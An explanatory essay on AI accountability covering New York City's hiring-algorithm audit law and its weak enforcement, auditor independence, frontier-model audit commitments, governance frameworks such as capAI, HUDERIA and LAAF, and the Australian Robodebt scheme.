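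Some employers may have paid for an audit and not published it. In a related study, auditors told researchers that clients had done this. At $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help applicants win a much larger discrimination case. The auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule (a ratio below 0.8). Yet only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were that low. The most likely explanation is that employers mostly published good results, but Wright and colleagues could not prove it. They did find that one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before their study began.

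The published reports were not much help to job seekers either. The students often gave up after clicking through 17 or more pages, and no report explained its results well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Employers could leave out groups that made up less than 2% of the data, and they did so for a fifth of the ratios, most of which concerned Indigenous people. A candidate who understood a bad result could ask for another way to apply, but the law does not generally require the employer to offer one.

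### What did the city do about it?

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department responsible for enforcement had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls to the city's information line, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department.

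Waiting for complaints would have been a poor way to enforce this law even with a working telephone line, because applicants can rarely tell that software rejected them, let alone whether the employer should have published an audit of it. The department also had a written procedure for assessing possible violations and could have consulted the city's technology office, but DLA Piper reports that it did neither. The Comptroller's 17 cases are potential violations that no court has confirmed, but if even a few are real, the department still missed most of the violations.

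The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, ask companies to demonstrate their tools. It has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money, more staff and a research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine set out a strategy for AI in autumn 2026 that emphasises enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale now advises companies to list any automated hiring tools they use, but it expects the department to concentrate on pricing and subscriptions as well as AI. A larger budget makes Local Law 144 easier to enforce, but the definition still lets employers exclude themselves.

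### Did employers comply only symbolically?

In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights laws. Many created policies, offices and procedures that showed a commitment to equality, whether or not these changed how managers treated people. Adopting such measures without the substance is called symbolic compliance. Judges and regulators may come to accept the measures as proof of compliance, so that the firms a law is meant to control help decide what it requires. Albiston and colleagues report that participants in their workshop saw the same process in software, where many organisations' practices did not match their audit reports, and other firms copied the visible measures because these had come to look legitimate.

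Kun uses the term "audit-washing" for audits that powerful organisations use to create an impression of accountability. Parts of the New York experience fit this description well. Some news outlets wrote that the law would make companies prove their software was free of bias, and an employer can encourage that belief by publishing a ratio of 0.92 calculated at the wrong cut-off. An auditor could also try several datasets and report the one with the best ratios.

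Symbolic compliance is a possible explanation only for the small group of employers that published something. Most employers showed no sign of compliance, although they could have bought an audit and published it if they had wanted a cheap symbol. An employer that declares itself outside the law or hides a bad result is better described as avoiding the law.

Some employers also changed how they hire. One told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that other employers avoided the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. Their applicants are no longer exposed to algorithmic bias but may still face bias from recruiters. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to work by making employers consider what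 their tools do and whether they need them.

The case that the audits are more than symbolic would be stronger if vendors regularly corrected their models after bad results, or if employers with published audits treated comparable applicants more equally than employers without them. Researchers cannot easily check either, because the city keeps no central collection of reports. Gerchick and colleagues even found companies replacing last year's audit with the new one at the same web address, which removes the record needed to measure progress.

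### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

Under Local Law 144, an auditor counts as independent if it has no financial stake in the employer or the result. But the employer still chooses and pays the auditor, so this would usually be classified as a commissioned audit, and an auditor known for harsh reports may find few clients.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat which suggests that the way auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects how truthfully they report. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the old system tended to report pollution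 just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors under the new system reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment alone would achieve. Pollution is also easier to check than hiring, because a second inspector can return to the same chimney. But a city could copy most of the design by charging employers a fee, assigning auditors itself and recalculating a sample of the ratios.

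Kun suggests that a neutral laboratory could test AI systems, like the one that makers of networking equipment pay to test whether their products work together. Those makers have a strong reason to want honest results, because customers will not buy a router that fails to connect. But an employer may never notice that its ranking software rejects good candidates, so market pressure alone would probably not sustain a strict laboratory for hiring tools.

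An independent auditor also needs access to evidence. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that New York's rules leave the auditor to decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The employer rents the software, and usually neither the employer nor the auditor can see the vendor's training data or code. The law places no duty on the vendor. An auditor can therefore calculate the impact ratio from past results but may be unable to find out why it is low. In the pymetrics audit, by contrast, the company helped the auditors work with its code, but it could have refused.

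### Will auditors check the frontier developers?

California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most capable models to disclose what part outside evaluators played in their risk assessments, but a company that used none can comply by saying so. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the 2026 paper that criticised system cards for vague accounts of outside testing, calls for auditors to verify developers' claims about safety and security, with deep, secure access to non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they check continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. Knowing an audit's level would let readers judge how much it could have found, beyond whether the company "passed".

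The US government has since obtained a promise of audits, but the promise does not specify their level. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary, and the deadlines follow from an accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September, which the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

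The companies must therefore hire their auditors at least a month before the deadline for the minimum standards. An auditor who starts in December may have to work from the company's own safety framework, which the company can rewrite. The deadlines also leave open who counts as independent, whether auditors may examine unreleased models and talk to staff in private, and whether they must publish what they find. New York's law did require publication, but some employers still withheld their results. An AI developer that receives a bad report in 2027 could also withhold it, unless the government or the developer's contract with the auditor requires it to tell someone.

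## How can ethical, legal and technical processes be run as one?

The vendor in the hiring case could have a thoughtful charter, a complete technical file and an accurate log and still sell software that penalises parents. The people who wrote the charter may never have met the engineers who chose the tests, and the lawyers may not see the test results until an applicant complains. To run these processes as one, an organisation has to make each group's work the starting point for the next. Managers turn a value into a requirement, and engineers turn the requirement into a measurable test. The organisation uses the record of that test to account for itself to a forum, then changes the system in response to the forum's judgement.

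The table follows one value through these five handovers. The test results are invented.

| Handover | Who acts | Resulting document | In the hiring case | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to requirement | The vendor's managers and lawyers, with parents' representatives | Product requirements | "Caring for a child should not cost anyone a job" becomes "a career break must not lower an applicant's score" | Parents who worked part-time or turned down a promotion |
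| Requirement to test | The vendor's engineers | Test plan | Engineers score 200 applications with and without a two-year gap, and the average may fall by at most 2 points | Longer breaks, and large penalties for a few people |
| Test to record | Engineers before release, then the vendor's and employer's systems | Signed test report and audit trail | The average falls by 1.25 points, and months later the log shows a score of 41 and an automatic rejection | Doubts that engineers discussed but never wrote down |
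| Record to account | The employer, with the vendor's help | Written explanation to the regulator | The applicant would have scored 66 without the gap, and the cut-off was 60 | Anything the regulator did not think to ask about |
| Judgement to change | The vendor's engineers and the employer's managers | Repair plan and a new version | The vendor retrains the model, and the employer makes recruiters read every application | Applicants whom the old version had already rejected |

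The software passed its test even though it broke the requirement. It took 25 points from each of ten applications, but the average across all 200 fell by only 1.25 points. By choosing an average, the engineers had in effect decided that a few parents could lose their chance of a job. Participants in the workshop described by Albiston and colleagues warned that choices about measurement often contain policy judgements like this, which then look objective because they are part of an algorithm. The vendor could limit the loss for any single application, but someone who understands the value behind the requirement would have to read the test plan and notice the problem.

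The first handover fails if the value is too vague to become a requirement. In *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, Williams, Cloete and colleagues give the example of the Montreal Declaration, which includes a principle that developers should respect people's autonomy but neither defines autonomy nor provides a way to enforce the principle. They recommend specifying who is accountable, to whom, for what, by which standards, for what purpose and by what mechanism. To answer these questions, a vendor would have to name the manager accountable for how its system treats career breaks and the body that can question that manager.

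More steps between the law and the code mean more chances for error. In the French housing benefits system, two sets of specifications, written by different groups, stand between the two, according to Merigoux's talk in the report by Könighofer and colleagues. Junior social workers trusted the software completely. More senior staff roughly understood how it worked but could not connect its behaviour to the law. French law also entitles people to an individual explanation of decisions made with such software, but none of the government systems that Merigoux's team examined provided one.

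A Danish research project shortened the chain by letting people who know the law draw it as a graph of steps and conditions. They can then simulate cases to check whether the graph works as they intended before software uses it to guide caseworkers. Thomas Hildebrandt, who presented the tool at the same seminar, said that many Danish public bodies use it through their case management software. The method suits procedural rules, such as a duty to hear someone before deciding her case. It would help less with a ban on discrimination, where compliance depends on results for many people.

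The last handover also needs planning, because a repair can introduce a new fault. Regulators of medical devices in the United States, Canada and Britain have published principles for change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes the changes it plans to make to a device and how it will test them. A vendor of hiring software could agree with its regulator not to sell any retrained version until it passes the career-break test.

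### Which frameworks connect the steps?

Four frameworks connect several of these steps, each from a different starting point. *capAI* (Floridi, Holweg and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure for checking a system against the EU AI Act. In November 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Safety engineers have long used assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptable for a particular use. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) presents the Layered Accountability Architecture Framework, which is based on a review of 122 studies.

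| Framework | What it joins | Who runs it | Evidence from the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| capAI | Ethical principles and the AI Act's requirements | The company that builds the system | Trials with firms announced, without results |
| HUDERIA | Human rights, risk assessment and consultation | The public body or company responsible for the system | Little published evidence of its effects |
| Assurance case | A legal or ethical claim and the technical evidence for it | The developer or operator writes it, and a regulator or independent assessor challenges it | Decades of use for physical safety, much less for fairness |
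| LAAF | Technical controls, human review and redress, mapped to European, American and international rules | Mainly the organisation that uses the system | None |

With the capAI procedure, a company turns ethical principles into criteria it can check at each stage of a system's life. In addition to this internal review, the company produces a summary for the EU's public database of high-risk systems and, if it wishes, a scorecard for customers, which CMS's *Complying with future AI regulations in Europe* compares to a health check. capAI covers the steps from ethical value to written record well. But Floridi and colleagues last revised it in July 2022, two years before the EU adopted the final AI Act, so a company would have to update it. An undated page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Assessment*, says that firms were helping to validate the procedure.

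The AI Act also lets providers of hiring tools carry out their own conformity assessments. The Act entrusts some other assessments to private bodies, and *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026) notes that scholars have criticised this because those bodies have contracts with the providers they assess.

HUDERIA is strongest at the first handover. An organisation analyses the setting where it will use the system, consults the people affected, assesses possible harms and plans how to prevent or repair them. It rates each harm by its severity, likelihood and reversibility, and by the number of people affected. The consultation would let parents object before the vendor wrote its requirements. However, the method is voluntary and does not include a standard that engineers can use to judge whether a test result is good enough.

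An assurance case starts with the claim somebody wants to make. For the hiring software, that claim might be "no applicant is denied an interview because of a career break". Three smaller claims could support it: the software gives the same score with and without a break, recruiters read every application below the cut-off, and the vendor would notice if a later version behaved differently. The vendor and employer then list the evidence for each. A reviewer would quickly find no evidence for the second claim, because the log shows that nobody opened those applications.

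Assurance cases have failed too. In September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and all fourteen people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. Its writers had largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe, because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. An assurance case is useful only if its writers are willing to find that its claim is false.

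LAAF divides an application built on a language model into four layers and names who answers for each. In the hiring case, the company that trained the model would answer for the model's origins, and the vendor for the application built on it. The employer and its recruiters would answer for human review, and the employer for governance, complaints and repairs. The organisation using the system can change its own procedures, but it cannot give orders to the company that trained the model. It can only choose another model, negotiate better terms or rely on regulation. Chaturvedi and colleagues believe that accountability most often fails at the boundary between these two organisations.

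LAAF's designers compared it with fourteen other frameworks on seven criteria, and only LAAF got full marks on all seven. The result means little, because they took the criteria from the gaps and tensions they had designed LAAF to address, and one person did the scoring. They gave capAI only partial credit for mapping its steps to regulation, although its creators wrote it for the AI Act. They gave LAAF full credit for stating how someone could evaluate it, although they acknowledge that nobody yet has the instruments to do so. They left out HUDERIA and assurance cases. They also state that the AI Act's high-risk duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but the EU had postponed those duties the month before.

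Their review of the literature is more informative than the scores. Tools are most mature close to the model, where engineers can log events and check outputs against documents. The evidence for human review and redress is much weaker, although legal requirements are most specific there. The studies covered enforcement and redress least of the five aspects of accountability the researchers looked for. The researchers also found that nobody had tested any of the fifteen frameworks in real use, so a company choosing between them has to judge them by their design.

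### Why did legal doubts not stop Robodebt?

From 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services used software to look for people it had paid too much in welfare benefits. The scheme, known as Robodebt, used no machine learning. The software took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight.

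Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. She correctly reported no income while unemployed. The software divided her A$26,000 by 26 fortnights and got A$1,000 for each, so she appeared to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. She had to find old payslips to show she owed nothing. Australian law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight, so the calculation was unlawful as well as inaccurate.

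An assistant director and lawyers raised concerns about the scheme before it began. In 2014 the assistant director objected that the proposal was going forward untested, according to *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023). That November, lawyers told the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, that averaging "did not accord with legislation", the Law Society Journal reports. There is no evidence that the department passed this advice on to Human Services. Human Services took legal advice three times in 2015, but according to the broadcaster SBS it never explicitly asked whether averaging was lawful.

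Later warnings came from outside the two departments. A tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled against averaging many times, but the scheme continued until 2019, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Each decision helped only the person who had appealed, so everyone else's debt remained. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, also asked Social Services for information. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concludes that an official intentionally misled the Ombudsman, or tried to, by leaving the 2014 advice out of the reply.

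In 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz drafted advice for Social Services that the practice was not legal. According to evidence reported by The Canberra Times, a manager told a deputy secretary about the advice, and he replied that it was "really clear that it's legal". The department left the advice in draft. The next year Madeleine Masterton challenged a A$40,000 debt in the Federal Court. InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reports that Human Services, which had by then received advice that the scheme was probably unlawful, dropped her debt and so avoided a ruling. The scheme ran for several more months.

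The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, and the Federal Court declared a debt based on averaging unlawful in another case that month. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced all averaged debts to zero, and the prime minister apologised, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024). Under the scheme, the government had claimed A$1.7 billion from 453,000 people. It had expected to save A$1.5 billion but lost A$565 million, a figure that the Australian Greens, a political party, attribute to the Royal Commission on their page *Robodebt*. Mothers told the commission that their children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

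The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, many of which would fix a specific point where one group passes information to another. It recommended that proposals sent to ministers come with legal advice on whether they need new legislation. Within three months of receiving draft advice, officials should either have it finalised or record why it does not need to be finalised. Departments should tell senior staff about important tribunal decisions, and the tribunal should publish them. Independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted 56 of the recommendations, at least in principle.

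Holding individuals to account has been harder. The Royal Commission put its referrals for civil and criminal action in a sealed chapter. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later declined to refer one official for prosecution because there would be reasonable doubt about the extent of his involvement and his state of mind.

Cryptographic proofs would not have helped, because the software did what its designers intended. More documents might not have helped either, since lawyers had already written down the most important fact in 2014 and officials could carry on without answering the advice. The frameworks above mainly help organisations to produce and connect documents, so an organisation that adopts one should also decide which documents can halt the work. For example, a vendor could block the release of any version that fails the career-break test until a named director has explained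 in writing why it should be released. The director could still write a bad explanation, but could not later claim to have been unaware of the problem.

### What makes the teamwork difficult?

Officials in the Robodebt scheme had reasons to avoid bad news. The 78 participants in the Virginia workshop of November 2024 reported that even people who want to co-operate across fields struggle to do so. The report by Albiston and colleagues draws mostly on experience from a US National Science Foundation programme that made 42 awards to 34 institutions between 2021 and 2023 for research on accountable software.

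In a survey before the workshop, the leaders of these projects said that the different fields often used the same words with different meanings, and that understanding one another took time. The fields also had different ideas of success. Computer scientists try to publish at leading conferences, but conference papers count for little in the social sciences, so a project can help one member's career but not another's. People who had worked together before found it easier to start. Computer scientists particularly valued working with lawyers, whom they seldom meet, and some said the collaboration led them to ask more ambitious questions.

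Companies have a similar problem. Research discussed at the workshop found that many breaches happen because developers do not know or understand their legal duties. Firms tend to leave compliance to lawyers, who may not see a product until engineers have made the important decisions. Large companies can afford privacy teams that build their own compliance tools, but participants said that smaller ones ignore the requirements. Regulators also lack good tools. A small hiring vendor might therefore have nobody who can turn a legal duty into a test, and its regulator might struggle to check whether the product complies.

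Participants also argued that not everyone wants accountability for the same reason. A business may care more about protecting its reputation than avoiding liability, and a company that buys software from another may mainly want prompt updates and quick responses to errors. These aims overlap with an applicant's interest in fair treatment, but a vendor can satisfy its customers without considering the applicant.

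The workshop produced informed opinion rather than measurements, and many participants held grants from the programme under discussion and had an interest in its continuing. The report does not compare mixed teams with ordinary ones, so it cannot show that lawyers and engineers who work together build fairer software. Participants proposed a laboratory where up to a dozen companies from one industry would work alongside researchers, policymakers and consumer advocates. Such a laboratory could help to show whether mixed teams build fairer software. Hiring would be a suitable industry, since vendors could try different ways of organising the work and then run the same tests on their products.

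### Should ethics be part of compliance or remain its critic?

The handovers work only if an organisation can turn ethics into requirements. In *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation*, Delacroix and Wagner (2021) argue that doing so can destroy much of what makes ethics useful. For them, ethics is the open question of how we should live, and people have to keep asking it as circumstances change. They want ethics to remain the law's "critical best friend".

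Delacroix and Wagner give the example of draft guidelines that the European Commission's expert group on AI published in December 2018. The group started from fundamental rights, such as human dignity, and derived principles such as "do good" and "do no harm". People can invoke a right in court, but almost any company can claim to follow a principle like "do good". Delacroix and Wagner fear that engineers will prefer the simple principles because they can build them into software, and that the rights will be lost as a result.

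Testing also cannot settle some ethical questions. The vendor can test whether its software penalises career breaks, but not whether software should rank people for jobs at all. Chaturvedi and colleagues concede that LAAF has a similar limit. If an organisation had every document in place and people still objected to the decision rule itself, the framework could not diagnose the problem. Symbolic compliance begins when a certificate gives a company a reason to stop asking such questions.

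Robodebt supports this side of the argument. In a passage Albanese quotes in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Royal Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Parliament could have made the scheme legal by passing a law that allowed averaging. The scheme would then have passed every legal check, but people who had never been overpaid would still have received demands for repayment. Only a critic who did not treat the law as the final standard could have objected.

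One reason to build ethics into compliance is that organisations can easily ignore critics. Google dissolved an AI ethics board little more than a week after creating it. Developers who read a code of ethics made much the same choices as those who did not. Williams and colleagues argue that principles such as transparency cannot take effect unless someone is held accountable for breaking them. Requirements can also reveal problems earlier than criticism does. If the vendor had limited the loss for each application, its engineers could have found the 25-point penalty before anyone lost an interview, whereas an outside critic would probably have learned of it from rejected applicants.

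The boundary between ethics and law is also less clear than the dispute suggests. Pistilli and colleagues draw on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that law is a system of principles that reflects a community's values, and that ethics should influence how judges interpret it. People demanded a ban on sex discrimination on moral grounds before legislators enacted one. Few people would now say that women lost something when the ban became enforceable, even though courts can apply it too narrowly.

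Delacroix and Wagner want ethics to have power, and their model is British medicine. Courts there long accepted a doctor's conduct as reasonable if a responsible body of doctors approved of it, and critics complained that judges were leaving moral questions to the profession. The General Medical Council's guidance mainly listed kinds of misconduct until 1995, when it began to describe what good practice requires. Delacroix and Wagner see this and other reforms as evidence of a profession that develops its standards with patients and the public, within limits set by law. They want strong regulation of people who work with data, along with similar professional bodies that can expel members.

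The comparison has a weakness, because a programmer whom the ACM expels can keep working, unlike a doctor who loses her licence. Delacroix and Wagner also point out that the ACM's rules do not make clear whether it would expel anyone for breaking its code. In 2019 Quebec's government proposed extending the licensing of engineers to some computing work. Microsoft and others opposed the plan, and Delacroix and Wagner agree that it covered far too much ordinary software. They would start with a short list of risky uses, such as political campaigning, and extend it slowly.

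Both sides could accept an arrangement in which one group runs the tests and another can question them. The vendor's engineers would check every version for a career-break penalty. A separate panel, including parents and recruiters, could change the requirement or ask whether the employer should use a ranking at all, and the vendor would have to reply in writing before its next release. If the vendor chose and paid the panel, its members would have the same reason to be lenient as an auditor who wants to keep a client, so it would be better for a regulator or professional body to appoint them.
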